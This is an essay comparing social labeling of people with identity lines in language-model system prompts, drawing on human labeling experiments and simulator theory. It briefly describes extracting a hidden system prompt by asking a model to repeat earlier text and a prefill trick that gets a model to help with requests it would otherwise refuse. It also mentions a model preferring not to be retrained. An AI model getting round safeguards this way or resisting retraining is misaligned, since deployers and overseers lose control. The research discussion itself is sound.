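# Do labels change language models the way they change people?

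## What a label is, for a person and for a language model

Telling people that they have a good trait can lead them to act as though they had it. Psychologists call this social labeling. The philosopher Christian Miller calls it virtue labeling when the trait is a moral one, such as honesty (*Should You Tell Everyone They're Honest?*, Nautilus, 2018). Companies and researchers who work with AI language models have a habit that looks much the same. Before a conversation starts, they give the model a short description of what it is. Psychologists usually explain the effect in people by motives, such as the wish to keep someone's good opinion, and it is far from obvious that a program trained to predict text has any such motive.

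The best-known human case is described in *Attribution versus persuasion as a means for modifying behavior* (Miller, Brickman and Bolen, 1975). It reports that fifth graders at an American school who were repeatedly told they were neat and tidy became tidier than those who were repeatedly told they should be.

For a language model, suppose a bank sets up a chatbot. Before a customer types anything, the bank's software gives the model a line of text: "You are an honest assistant." The customer never sees this line, but it may change the model's answers. Commercial products open in a similar way. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) quotes the first line of ChatGPT's hidden text as of July 2025: "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI." The researchers got it by asking the model to repeat everything above their message. Using the same method, they found a statement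 of identity within the first two lines for Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude.

### Labels, commands and praise

A label is a statement that someone has a trait or an identity. "You are honest" describes the hearer, truly or falsely, while "Be honest" is a command that the hearer can obey or ignore. Cornelissen, Dewitte and colleagues (2008), in *Whatever People Say I Am That's What I Am*, compare a social label to the label on a bottle of wine, which describes the contents. But people who label others often expect the label to improve them, which no one expects of a wine label. The philosopher Mark Alfano, in *Character as Moral Fiction*, argues that calling people virtuous works as a self-fulfilling prophecy, and that this is a reason to do it even if most people lack those virtues.

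Commands and labels are harder to separate than their grammar suggests, because a command can imply a label. A teacher who tells a class to be tidy implies that it is not tidy now. To explain their result, Miller, Brickman and Bolen suggest that persuasion is often less effective because a message like "you should be neat" carries a negative label. They also suggest that labels have the advantage of hiding the speaker's intent to persuade. Christian Miller gives a classroom version of the contrast. A teacher worried about cheating can ask pupils not to cheat, or can give them a reputation to lose by saying that such a trustworthy class needs no separate desks.

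Praise for a single act also differs from a label because it concerns only something already finished. The psychologist Adam Grant has described an experiment by Joan Grusec and Erica Redler in which children gave some of their marbles to poor children. The experimenter told some of them that this "was a nice and helpful thing to do" and praised the character of others. Praise for character is a label, and it also applies to things the child has not done yet, which can do harm. *High fives motivate*, a paper on how praise affects children, cites earlier research in which children who had heard "You're a good drawer" showed less motivation after a failure than children who had heard "You did a good job drawing".

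A label can also follow an act and change what the act seems to mean. Cornelissen and colleagues asked people to choose a television from a list of seven. Nearly everyone picked the set with the best picture and sound, which also had the top environmental score. The researchers then described the typical person who preferred that set as "very concerned with the environment, and ecologically conscious". Participants already had a good reason to choose the set for its quality, but the label attributed their choice to a more flattering motive.

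Labels are even harder to separate from instructions in prompts for language models. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a study of lie detection, used honest and dishonest versions of many prompts. It separated identity wordings ("You are an AI designed to be fundamentally truthful") from instruction wordings, and had another category for hybrids. Its standard prompt, taken from earlier work, is arguably a hybrid, because "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" instructs the model to play a part and also labels that part.

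Anthropic wrote most of its system prompt for Claude, in the version dated 1 September in *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), as third-person descriptions that serve as instructions. For example, "Claude never curses unless the person asks" is phrased as a statement but is clearly meant to stop Claude from cursing. The prompt also contains a real label, "Claude is honest by default". Anthropic included it to support the style rule that Claude should avoid words like "honestly" because an honest speaker doesn't need them.

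So grammar alone cannot distinguish labels from commands. A more useful test is whether the sentence describes a particular behavior or a trait that would lead to many behaviors. By that test, the line about cursing is a command and the line about honesty is a label. Any experiment that compares labels with commands has to keep the content the same and change only the form, which is difficult.

### How a chat model is made and run

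Developers build a chat model in two stages. In pre-training, they train a neural network on an enormous collection of books, articles, code and web pages, adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until it predicts well what comes next in a text. The result is a base model. Much of the text is by or about people, so predicting it well requires some grasp of how particular people talk and what they want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a short story in which Linda asks David for a job reference without knowing that he is after the same job. A model cannot continue that story sensibly without keeping track of what each of them knows and intends. A character, or persona, is a pattern of traits, beliefs and ways of speaking that a model can reproduce in this way.

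A base model can act as a crude chatbot if someone writes a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", stops where the Assistant is about to speak, and lets the model continue. Marks and colleagues cite work from 2021 in which researchers put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant before the real one. This didn't change the model's parameters. The model was still predicting text, and after fourteen examples of a helpful Assistant, another helpful answer was the most likely continuation.

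Post-training makes this reliable. Developers adjust the parameters again using dialogues in the same format, making helpful and accurate replies in the Assistant's turn more likely and harmful ones less likely. After that, the model plays the Assistant by default, without sample conversations. "The Assistant" here means the character, not the network that produces its lines or the product that a company sells. Marks and colleagues hold that the character's traits explain most of what a chat model does, though they are unsure how complete that explanation is.

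When someone uses the finished model, its parameters stay fixed, but the context varies. The context is the text the model reads when it answers. It normally begins with a system prompt from whoever deploys the model, followed by the conversation so far and the user's latest message. The software adds each reply to the context, and the model works from the whole of it again when the next message arrives. In an ordinary chat, the model has no other record of what has happened. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's published rules for model behavior, likewise says that the assistant "can only rely on what's observable in the current interaction".

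Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company's apps begin every conversation with a system prompt, which provides information such as the date and encourages certain behaviors. The same prompt does not apply to the API, which other developers use to connect their own software to the model.

People who experiment on a commercial chatbot cannot see all the text the model receives. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) asked Claude about a rule that it seemed to know but that he could not find in the published prompt. Claude answered that the prompt is followed by further blocks, including notes on its memory system and tools. A model's account of its own context is weak evidence, but the rule must have come from somewhere. Anthropic also discloses that it may append a reminder to a user's message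 in a long conversation, to help Claude keep to its instructions. A researcher who types "you are honest" into such an app is therefore adding one label to text that may already contain others.

### Where a model can receive a label

There are three places to put a label, and they differ most in what happens when the conversation ends.

A label usually comes from the system prompt, which is written by the party that set the model up and is present from the first word. The label disappears with the rest of the context when the conversation ends, but the next conversation opens with the same prompt, so the effect returns for every customer until the deployer edits the line. This is closer to a teacher calling a pupil tidy every morning than to a lasting disposition, although it looks like a lasting disposition from outside.

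A label in a user's message ("you're the most honest assistant I've used") arrives after the system prompt and competes with it. OpenAI gives every instruction a level of authority, and its models are supposed to follow the higher one when instructions conflict. A label fits awkwardly into this scheme because it isn't an instruction. Under OpenAI's rules, users can change tone and style implicitly, but only an explicit instruction should override the defaults of truthfulness and objectivity. If the training worked as intended, a user who calls the model a joker could make it funnier but should not be able to make it less truthful. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully match these intentions.

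The user's label used to disappear with the chat. It still may, but Claude can now carry context from one chat into new ones, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) add that since July 2026 this memory has consisted of separate entries that Claude reads and updates during conversations, and that by late August it was on by default for individual plans and off by default for organizations. If a user's remark about Claude's character ends up in such an entry, Claude can read it as a written note weeks later. A label can also be lost within a chat. Since November 2025 Anthropic's apps have summarized the earlier messages when a chat nears its maximum length, so a label from the first message may survive only in paraphrase or drop out.

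The third place for a label is training text. A developer or researcher writes the label into documents and trains the model on them. Unlike the other two methods, this changes the model's parameters. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When they later told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. A label learned this way remains after a conversation ends and is present for every user. There is no visible text to delete, and removing the label takes more training.

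### Durability, generalization and relabeling

Durability is how long a label's effect lasts, especially once the label is gone. Psychologists can't erase a remark from a child's memory, so they wait and test again. In the 1975 study, the delayed tests came several weeks after the initial ones, according to Macmillan's textbook caption *Effect of attribution compared with persuasion*. Christian Miller thinks we still don't know whether virtue labels work for more than a short time, and he would want studies that follow the same people for months or years.

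With a model, researchers can actually remove the label. If they delete it and start a new conversation, its effect is certain to disappear, because the parameters are the same and the context contains no trace of the label. They can learn more by deleting the label partway through a conversation and keeping the replies the model gave under it, or by leaving the label in place and counting how many turns pass before the model's behavior starts to depart from it.

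Generalization is how far the effect spreads to acts and situations absent from the label's wording. A girl who hears that she is tidy may stop dropping paper in the classroom, and the effect generalizes further if she also clears her desk or her bedroom. A model with "You are an honest assistant" in its system prompt may report facts more carefully. It may also admit its own mistakes and decline to write a misleading advertisement, or it may only use words like "frankly" more often.

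Relabeling means giving a contrary label to a person or model that already has one. For example, a girl who has been called tidy moves to a new school, where the teacher calls her messy. A user tells an assistant previously labeled honest that it is a born liar, or the bank that deploys the assistant replaces the first line of its prompt with a different one. The earlier label's effect might persist, blend with the later one's, or disappear.

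These three measures matter because showing that a label changes behavior does little to explain why. Even for people, Christian Miller finds no widely accepted model of how labeling works. Labeled people may come to believe the label, or they may only know that somebody else believes it and want to avoid disappointing them. Either way, the usual explanation is a motive account, in which people want to be consistent with their self-image and to be approved of. For language models, a rival explanation is the simulator account, in which a label merely changes which character the model predicts. We would expect more honest answers after "you are honest" under both accounts, so an experiment that finds only this cannot show whether the human explanation applies to models or the effect has another cause.

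## Two explanations of why labels work, and what each predicts

The theories behind the motive account were originally meant to explain why people change their opinions to fit what they have already done. In a classic 1959 experiment, participants turned pegs on a board until they were bored. The experimenter then paid some of them $1 and others $20 to tell the next participant that the task was enjoyable. The participants later rated the task from −5 to 5. Those paid $1 gave it 1.35 on average, and those paid $20 gave it −0.05.

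### Discomfort, self-image and other people's expectations

*Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes three theories of such results. Leon Festinger, one of the experimenters, had proposed in 1957 that conflicting thoughts cause discomfort, which people relieve by changing their thoughts. He called this cognitive dissonance. Participants who lied for $1 had almost no excuse, unlike those paid $20, but they could feel better by deciding that the pegs had been rather interesting.

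Dissonance theory alone doesn't predict whether a label will change behavior. Suppose a girl who believes she is tidy drops a wrapper. She can end the discomfort by picking it up, but she can also decide that one wrapper doesn't count, or that she isn't so tidy. Dissonance makes her tidier only if picking up the wrapper is easier than giving up the label.

In his 1969 version of dissonance theory, Elliot Aronson argued that a conflict matters when it threatens a firm expectation about oneself, above all the belief that one is moral or competent. "You are honest" should therefore have a stronger effect than "you are a morning person", because few people can comfortably conclude that they are dishonest.

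Daryl Bem's 1972 theory of self-perception holds that people work out their own attitudes much as an onlooker would, from what they do and the circumstances in which they do it. The theory doesn't require inner conflict. Someone who praised a dull task for only $1 would conclude that they must have liked it a little. A label would then be one more piece of information about oneself. To turn the theory into a computer simulation, Matyas and colleagues reduced it to three questions: what kind of person am I, what kind of situation is this, and what would someone like me do here? None of these involves a wish to be consistent. Strictly speaking, Bem's theory falls outside the motive account, and it is surprisingly close to the simulator account. If Bem is right about people, they may differ from language models less than the usual contrast suggests.

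Alfano's theory is about labels themselves. According to a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argues that publicly calling people honest leads them to think of themselves as honest and to believe that others expect honesty from them. They then try to live up to both. This works only if the label is plausible and the person understands the virtue correctly. If someone calls a dishonest politician honest, the politician may conclude that the speaker is easy to fool. Labels work best right after an act that fits them.

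Alfano (2013), in *Identifying and Defending the Hard Core of Virtue Ethics*, calls the result factitious virtue, a simulation of real virtue that people can bring about by arranging situations well. He mentions that Roman followers of the philosopher Epicurus decorated household objects with his image, and he suspects that a statue of Epicurus in their garden was there to make them feel watched. The reviewer notes that factitious virtue needs constant social reinforcement and is therefore unstable over time. The reviewer also reasonably objects that parents and teachers have always told children they are kind and honest, so if labels worked as well as Alfano thinks, there should be more virtuous behavior than he finds.

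As Christian Miller warned, none of this amounts to an established theory of labeling. He adds in Nautilus that many participants in labeling experiments could not recall their label. People can hardly be deliberately trying to live up to a description they have forgotten, although their self-image might stay changed even if they forget what changed it.

### The model as a simulator of characters

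*Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, is the best-known statement of the simulator account. It compares a language model to the laws of physics, which govern a hungry animal without having its goal of eating. Similarly, a model can produce a character who has a goal without having that goal itself, since it could just as easily continue a story about a character with the opposite goal. janus calls the model a simulator and the characters simulacra, which are short-lived and can replace one another when the scene changes.

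On this account, a label works as a description of the speaker. When a book or web page describes someone as honest, that person's next lines are more likely to be true than a random speaker's. A model that has learned this pattern will produce more truthful lines after "You are an honest assistant", even if it doesn't care about honesty or anyone's opinion.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) compares a language model to an improvising performer. It argues that many characters fit the text at each point and that each new line rules some of them out, so the model doesn't choose one character at the start and stick to it. The paper illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. A person playing the game thinks of an object and answers questions about it. A model that has nowhere to write an object down only produces answers that fit the earlier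 ones. If the guesser gives up, the model names an object, but if the guesser regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that fits the answers equally well. The character description at the top of the prompt is necessarily brief, so the conversation will extend it and may overwrite it.

Both works are mainly about base models. Shanahan and colleagues say it is unclear how further training affects their picture, and that the distinction between simulator and character may become less clear. The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues extends the idea to finished chat models. It treats post-training as evidence about the Assistant. In this model, training on a reply to a user's message makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply. *R$^2$A* (2026), a paper on giving models personas, takes the theory to mean that post-training and the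 conversation's context together shape the character. It also separates selecting a character from realizing it in a whole sequence of actions. A label could therefore select an honest character that the model then plays badly.

In the strictest version of the theory, training only shifts the odds among characters the base model could already play. Marks and colleagues think this is too strong, and they report an experiment that counts against it. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin. Heads meant Claude would solve a problem about dice, and tails meant it would help poison a city's water. A pure predictor should give the two outcomes roughly equal chances, whichever one the Assistant would prefer. The base model did so in most variants of the test, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the user's sentence with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%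 of the time.

Marks and colleagues describe several views of how the network relates to the Assistant character. At one extreme, the network has its own goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. On a view in between, training has added a simple mechanism that switches between characters, perhaps to keep users engaged. They don't think the evidence settles which view is right. On the operating-system view, a label can work only through the character. If the network has its own goals, a label might change how the Assistant behaves without changing those goals.

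### The formula, with an example

The account can be written as a formula:

P(answer | context) = sum over characters of P(character | context) × P(answer | character, context)

The vertical bar means "given". The formula multiplies the probability that each character is speaking by the probability that the character would give the answer, then adds up the results to get the answer's overall probability. *PICLe* (2024) uses a formula of this kind to bring out a chosen persona by picking the example statements that most favor it and putting them in the prompt. The formula does not imply that anyone could find separate characters inside the network. Shanahan and colleagues explicitly take no position on that, and the same probabilities can be divided among characters in many ways.

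A label changes the first factor, the probability of each character. Suppose that only two characters are possible, an honest one and a shifty one, and that the odds of the honest one start at 1.5, a probability of 60%. Each piece of text multiplies these odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the text is if the speaker is honest than if the speaker is shifty. Let "you are honest" have a ratio of 4, and let "you are a liar" have a ratio of 1/10.

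Answers count as evidence too. If the honest character answers awkward questions honestly 90% of the time and the shifty one does so 60% of the time, each honest answer multiplies the odds in favor of the honest character by 1.5. Five honest answers multiply them by about 7.6.

| What the context contains | Odds of the honest character | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither labels nor answers | 1.5 | 60% |
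| "You are honest" | 6 | 86% |
| "You are honest", then "you are a liar" | 0.6 | 38% |
| "You are honest", then five honest answers | 45.6 | 98% |
| "You are honest", five honest answers, then "you are a liar" | 4.6 | 82% |
| Five honest answers, with the label deleted | 11.4 | 92% |

The contrary label is equally strong in both cases, but it lowers the probability of the honest character to 38% without the five answers and only to 82% with them. Past conduct protects a label only because it is evidence about who is speaking. The calculation includes no desire for consistency or approval, even though the second model seems from outside to be defending its reputation. So if an experimenter finds that a model resists relabeling after behaving well, that alone doesn't show that the model has such a desire.

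Marks and colleagues mention a well-known trick that fits this explanation. If someone writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "Sure, I'm happy to help you", and lets the model continue, it may help with a request it would otherwise refuse. A refusal is unlikely to follow those words, which could explain why the model helps, although its behavior also looks like a desire to keep its word.

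Bad conduct is stronger evidence of character than good conduct. The honest character gives a dishonest answer 10% of the time and the shifty one 40% of the time, so a single dishonest answer has a likelihood ratio of 1/4 for honest over shifty, which exactly cancels the label. Cleo Nardo makes the general point in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* that polite people are always polite, while rude people are rude only some of the time. Alfano makes the same argument about human virtue. A single tails proves that a coin doesn't have two heads, while a single heads is only weak evidence that it does.

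Nardo goes further and conjectures that long conversations tend to end with the bad character, because it can imitate the good one but the good one can't imitate it. This can happen only so often, because a perfect predictor's own answers don't change the probability of either character on average. Just after the label, the model has an 86% chance of answering honestly, which would raise the probability of the honest character to 90%, and a 14% chance of answering dishonestly, which would lower it to 60%. The average is still 86%. In this example, the shifty character could take over completely in at most 14% of conversations, unless users' messages pushed the model that way. Only about half of the labeled conversations would begin with five honest answers in a row.

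The example is heavily simplified. The ratios are invented, and a real model can play far more than two characters. Multiplying the ratios assumes that, once the character is known, the answers don't depend on the label or on one another. But an honest answer may be weaker evidence that the character is honest if the character has just been ordered to be honest. The example also assumes that characters never change, though in stories honest people often become corrupt. Finally, the order of events doesn't affect the final odds in the example, but in real text a late revelation can change the meaning of what came before.

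A label changes the odds between characters more than it changes behavior. In the example, the probability of the honest character falls from 86% to 38%, but the chance of an honest next answer falls only from 86% to 71%, because even the shifty character is usually honest. Post-training may also have pushed the starting odds much higher than 1.5. If they are 99 to 1, the honest label raises the probability from 99% to 99.7%, too little to notice, while the contrary label on its own lowers it to 91%. On the simulator account, an honesty label may therefore seem useless in experiments on a model that already plays an honest Assistant.

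### What the accounts predict

A third possible explanation is that the label works as an implicit command. System prompts can phrase instructions as descriptions, so a chat model may treat "You are honest" as a polite way of saying "Be honest" and comply. If so, the label's effect reveals little about self-images or characters. The simulator account can partly accommodate this idea, because a helpful Assistant is a character who would follow an implied request, but the two explanations predict different results.

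If a label has given someone a new self-image, the effect should outlast the words, at least until it fades from lack of reinforcement. For a model, the motive account therefore predicts that some of the effect will remain after an experimenter deletes the label and keeps the replies. The simulator account predicts this too, as the last row of the example shows, but only to the extent that the replies display the trait, so nothing should remain if they were about the weather. If the label is an implicit command, it stops applying when the experimenter deletes it.

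Lapses distinguish the two explanations better than deletion does. A person who wants to be honest may try to make up for a lie, although dissonance theory also allows for them to excuse it. A simulator has no reason to make amends unless the character it is simulating would. It should treat the lie as evidence that the speaker was never very honest, and so produce more lies.

The motive account predicts that a label's effect will spread as far as the labeled person's idea of the trait, and further when someone whose opinion matters is watching. The simulator account predicts that the effect will spread to anything that appears alongside the trait in text. Marks and colleagues cite a model that learned to use archaic bird names and then stated that the United States has 38 states.

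The motive account predicts that people will resist a contrary label because it threatens their self-image, and that they will resist more the longer they have lived by the first label. It also predicts that order matters, because the first label has already shaped the self-image by the time the second arrives. For a simulator, the contrary label is more evidence to weigh against the rest. For a model that is only obeying, the outcome should depend on which speaker has more authority or spoke last, and good conduct between the two labels should make little difference.

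| | Motive account | Simulator account | Implicit command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durability, after deleting the label and keeping the replies | Effect remains while the self-image does | Effect remains as far as the replies show the trait | Effect ends |
| Durability, after one lapse | Amends or excuses | More lapses | Command still applies |
| Generalization | To acts that belong to the trait, especially in front of others | To whatever accompanies the trait in text | To what the command reasonably covers |
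| Relabeling | Resistance that grows with commitment | Old and new evidence combine | Authority or recency decides |
| Own conduct against identical conduct by another | Own conduct has extra weight | Conduct counts only as evidence about the speaker | Neither matters much |

The motive and simulator accounts both predict that exaggerated labels will fail, so such labels don't help to tell the accounts apart. Alfano requires a plausible label, and Christian Miller expects labels to weaken as people grow suspicious of them. Nardo expects exaggerated labels to fail on models for a different reason. Text that gives a character an IQ of 9000 is probably fiction, and often bad fiction, in which supposed geniuses make stupid mistakes. A model may therefore give worse answers when the prompt gives a character that IQ than when it just calls the character smart.

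### Traits nobody mentioned, and whose conduct counts

The simulator account's riskiest prediction is that a label also changes traits unrelated to it. Suppose honest characters in the training text also tend to live in the country and use short words. Then a model labeled honest should use shorter words and perhaps say it lives in the country. Neither a wish to be seen as honest nor an order to be honest would make anyone claim to live in the country.

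Matyas and colleagues found something similar by accident. Their simulated participants originally started the day in a library, which the researchers had meant to be neutral. Combined with the participants' interest in joining a study, this setting led the model to play academic types who objected to the ethics of the experiment. The researchers fixed the problem by letting each character start somewhere that suited them. They noticed this while debugging and had no controlled comparison, but it is what we would expect if small cues select whole characters.

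A proper test would need to measure which traits occur together in text before anyone looks at the model's behavior. Otherwise a researcher can invent a suitable character for almost any result. The test would also need a trait that people don't associate with honesty, since a person labeled honest might become blunt because they think honest people are blunt.

The other test concerns the model's past conduct. A researcher could show one copy of a model five honest answers as its own earlier replies, and show another copy the same answers as the work of a different assistant. If the model feels bound by what it has done, the first copy should behave more honestly. But a simulator should show the same difference, because a character's past honesty is better evidence about that character than another's is.

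One way to compare the two speakers on equal evidence is to have the model continue both speakers' lines. The researcher measures how much five honest answers by the Assistant change its next answer, and how much five honest answers by Bob change the model's prediction of his. If the model is only predicting characters, and starts out equally unsure about both, the changes should be about the same size. A larger change for the Assistant would suggest that the model's own conduct affects it beyond its value as evidence. Post-training complicates this, because the model has seen far more of the Assistant than of Bob and should start with firmer expectations about it. Those expectations would normally make the Assistant's answers change less, so a larger change would be even stronger evidence of an added effect.

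An act done freely also reveals more about a character than the same act done on orders. If a model's later opinions shift more after an essay it chose to write than after one it had to write, both accounts can explain the result.

### Could a simulated person have a simulated motive?

A serious objection to setting the accounts against each other is that both could be true at different levels. People in the training text want to be consistent and want others to think well of them. A model that accurately predicts a humanlike character should also predict those wishes, and so should produce the behavior they cause. Motives would then explain what the character does, and prediction would explain why there is a character at all.

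The leading versions of the simulator account allow for this. Shanahan and colleagues hold that a character can appear to have beliefs and goals even though the simulator has none, not even simulated ones. Marks and colleagues go further and recommend reasoning about the Assistant as we would about a person. They say that if we know Claude prefers not to answer harmful requests, we can predict that it would also prefer not to be retrained to answer them. By the same logic, an Assistant that sees itself as honest might resist being called a liar for much the same reasons a person would.

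The objection is right in principle, but it makes the simulator account harder to test, because either result could be explained by the character the model is playing. A model that resists relabeling could be playing a character who cares about its reputation, and one that doesn't could be playing an easygoing character. Testing the account requires an independent reason to expect one character or the other.

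Simulations by Matyas and colleagues suggest that giving a model a humanlike character does not automatically give it the relevant motives. They used Gemma 2, a fairly small model from Google, to play participants in three classic experiments. Each participant had a personality and childhood memories. For some participants, the model also had to work through a series of questions based on Festinger's, Aronson's or Bem's theory before acting. The researchers called the participants without these questions minimal actors.

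In one experiment, the experimenter told participants they would have to eat a dead worm, then ten minutes later offered to let them measure it instead. In the original study, 80% still chose to eat it. In the simulation, 60% of participants did so with Festinger's questions, 78% with Aronson's and 86% with Bem's. None of the minimal actors did. In another experiment, participants chose between two products they had rated about equally desirable, then rated both again. The chosen product's rating rose by 1.18 to 1.55 points with the theories' questions and by 0.20 points without them.

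So the model could act out a need for consistency when the software explicitly described one, but a life story alone did not produce it. The positive results are weak evidence of what models do by themselves, because the researchers adjusted the simulations until the human effects appeared. They gave participants a memory of having no ethical concerns about the study, and they told those in the Festinger version that people usually rationalize what they have done. The negative result is more informative, though it comes from one small model well behind current ones. A stronger model might fill in a character's motives unprompted.

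A researcher could test where such a motive lies, if it exists, by giving the same label, "honest", to several characters who differ in how much they care about consistency and reputation, such as an anxious civil servant and a cheerful drifter who forgets yesterday's promises. If the motive belongs to the character, the civil servant should resist a contrary label and the drifter should be indifferent to it. If both resist equally, and the model is playing both convincingly, the resistance probably comes from something that training gave the network as a whole. The coin-toss result suggests that this is a real possibility, because the Assistant's preferences showed up there in a sentence that belonged to the user.

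## Experiments that label people

In 1975, the psychologist Richard Miller and his colleagues tried to get fifth graders to stop littering and to clean up after other people. They told some children that they were tidy, told others that they should be tidy, and gave a control group neither message. According to a caption in a Macmillan textbook, the children labeled as tidy showed the greatest gain in using the wastebasket.

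*Attribution versus persuasion as a means for modifying behavior* describes a second experiment, on second graders' self-esteem and achievement in mathematics. Researchers repeatedly told some children that they had the ability to do well, and others that they had the motivation. Both groups did better than children who were told that they ought to do well and children who were told nothing. This is difficult to explain as plain obedience, because a child can't decide to be good at subtraction the way they can decide to pick up a wrapper. If the labels raised scores, they presumably did so by making children try harder or give up later. But children who were simply rewarded for solving problems also did well, so labels were not the only method that worked.

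One weakness of school experiments like these is that children copy one another. If two or three start using the wastebasket, the rest may follow, in which case thirty tidy children provide much less evidence than thirty independent cases would. An adult who keeps calling a group tidy may also begin to treat the children differently.

### A generous person at the door

Kraut (1973), in *Effects of Social Labeling on Giving to Charity*, tested labels on adults at their front doors in New Haven, Connecticut. A woman collecting for the Heart Association asked each householder for money. She told a random half of those who gave "You are a generous person" and said she wished she met more people like them. She handed a leaflet to everyone who refused, and told a random half of them that she was giving it even to "people like you who are uncharitable". One to two weeks later a bearded young man,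 who didn't know which householders she had labeled, came to collect for multiple sclerosis.

Donors labeled charitable gave the second charity 70 cents on average, and unlabeled donors gave 41 cents. The label seems to have worked mostly by persuading more people to give anything, since 62% of labeled donors gave and 47% of the others did. Among people who had refused the first time, those labeled uncharitable gave 23 cents and those without a label gave 33 cents, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Kraut suggests that these people may have rejected the label, or that they were already giving so little that their donations could hardly fall.

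He used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, so results reach significance more easily. With the more common two-tailed test, the combined effect of the two labels would narrowly miss the 5% threshold.

A more serious problem is that the second canvasser could not reach 38% of the donors who had been labeled charitable, but missed only 17% or 18% of each other group. Kraut reports that most of these people simply weren't home, and there is no obvious reason why the label would have affected that. Still, if some of them saw him and chose not to answer the door, the label's effect is smaller than it looks. If everyone he missed would have given nothing, the averages would be about 43 cents with the label and 34 cents without it, and the gap would shrink from 29 cents to 9.

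Kraut also found that among householders who received no label, the size of the first gift hardly predicted the size of the second. Among labeled householders the correlation was 0.64, though he warns that this figure exaggerates the effect. He concludes that people don't usually infer much about their character from a small donation, and that some may even feel they have done their share. In his account, a remark from the canvasser makes them notice what they did. A label can therefore work by prompting people to form a self-image from their own conduct, without supplying a new one.

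### New situations and forgotten labels

The second canvasser also collected used goods for Goodwill, a charity that works with disabled people. Neither label affected how much people gave him or whether they accepted a donation bag. Some householders said they saw Goodwill as a service for taking away things they no longer wanted. If that is why the labels had no effect, they influenced only what householders regarded as charity, as we would expect if the motive account of generalization is right. But Kraut thought these gifts depended mostly on how many unwanted goods people had, which could also explain the result.

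Joan Grusec and Erica Redler's marble experiment is a better test of generalization, because the children later had other chances to give and share. After giving marbles to poor children, they were praised either for their character or for the act. A couple of weeks later, eight-year-olds praised for their character were more generous than those praised for the act. Praise for character had no lasting effect on five-year-olds, and by the age of ten both kinds of praise worked about equally well. Adam Grant suggests that the youngest children may not yet have thought of moral character as a stable part of themselves. The oldest may have been able to turn "that was a nice thing to do" into "I am nice" without help.

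These age differences fit the idea that labels work through a self-image, since a label could then affect only a child who has one. But such a pattern can also appear by chance when researchers divide a modest sample into several age groups.

Christian Miller mentions in Nautilus a 1970s study in which Roger Jensen and Shirley Moore told some boys that they were cooperative and others that they were competitive. Later the same day, the boys played a tower-building game. Many had forgotten their label by then, but the "cooperative" group placed twice as many blocks. The comparison is between two labels, so we can't tell whether one made boys cooperate or the other made them compete. Forgetting the label also doesn't prove that nothing conscious remained, since a boy might forget that an adult called him cooperative and still remember that the adult seemed pleased with him.

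The article also gives figures for an experiment on adults by Angelo Strenta and William DeJong. Some participants were told that they were kind and thoughtful. A few minutes later an actor dropped 500 computer punch cards, and these participants picked up 163.5 cards on average, compared with 84.4 for people without a label. But a compliment also puts people in a good mood, which makes them more helpful. The effects of a good mood last about twenty minutes, according to the review of Alfano's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Mood could explain the punch card result, but it could hardly explain a donation to a stranger a week or more later.

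### Labels that worked only on distracted people

The television experiments by Cornelissen and colleagues have much better controls. The participants were students choosing televisions from a list on paper, although Christian Miller's summary describes them as customers looking for televisions. The main result is strange, because the label worked only when something else occupied the students' minds.

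After choosing a television, some students read the environmental label. Fifteen minutes later, each student made five choices between a cheap product and a greener, more expensive one. Half of the students had to remember a six-digit number, either while reading the label (Studies 1 and 2) or while choosing the products (Study 3). The table shows the average number of green choices out of five.

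| | Distracted, label | Distracted, no label | Attentive, label | Attentive, no label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 3.67 | 2.29 | 2.53 | 2.65 |
| Study 2 | 2.94 | 1.62 | 1.86 | 2.00 |
| Study 3 | 3.15 | 1.76 | 1.90 | 2.09 |

The label raised the average number of green choices by more than one among distracted students and had no effect on attentive ones. Each average comes from only about 16 to 20 students. The effect on distracted students is between 1.0 and 1.4 standard deviations, which is suspiciously large for such a small intervention. However, the same pattern appeared in three separate samples.

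The researchers think attentive students ignore the label because they remember choosing the television for its picture and sound, and recognize the label as an attempt at persuasion. They tested this in Study 2 by asking half the students, straight after the label, to rate how much each feature of the televisions had mattered to them. The table leaves these students out. After this reminder of their real reasons, distracted students made 2.16 green choices with a label and 2.24 without one, so the effect had disappeared. The other students rated the features only at the end. Among them, those who had read the label while distracted gave the environmental score 15% of the total importance, compared with 10% or 11% in the other groups, so they seem to have changed their minds about why they had picked the television.

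This looks more like what Daryl Bem called self-perception than a wish to live up to a reputation. The students were alone with a screen in a cubicle, and the label described a typical consumer. Nobody who had praised them would see what they bought. If they had been trying to deserve a compliment, paying attention to it should have strengthened the label's effect.

Study 4 replaced the number with repeated decisions. Students bought ten bags of potato chips in each of three rounds, believing the price of biodegradable bags would fall if their group bought enough of them. Students who had read the label and students who had read a plea for green shopping behaved alike for two rounds. In the third round, the labeled students bought 8.65 biodegradable bags on average and the others bought 7.06. Cornelissen and colleagues think the repeated decisions distracted the students enough for the label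 to take effect. That is possible, but they did not measure distraction. Every student had also just learned that the group had failed twice, and a label might make people more willing to persist after a failure.

Even so, the authors expect labels to work widely, because shoppers are usually thinking about something else. The purchases in the first three studies were hypothetical, so the students could choose green products without paying for them. Real shoppers, even distracted ones, have less reason to go along with a flattering message on a package.

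### Self-image, other people's expectations or a reminder

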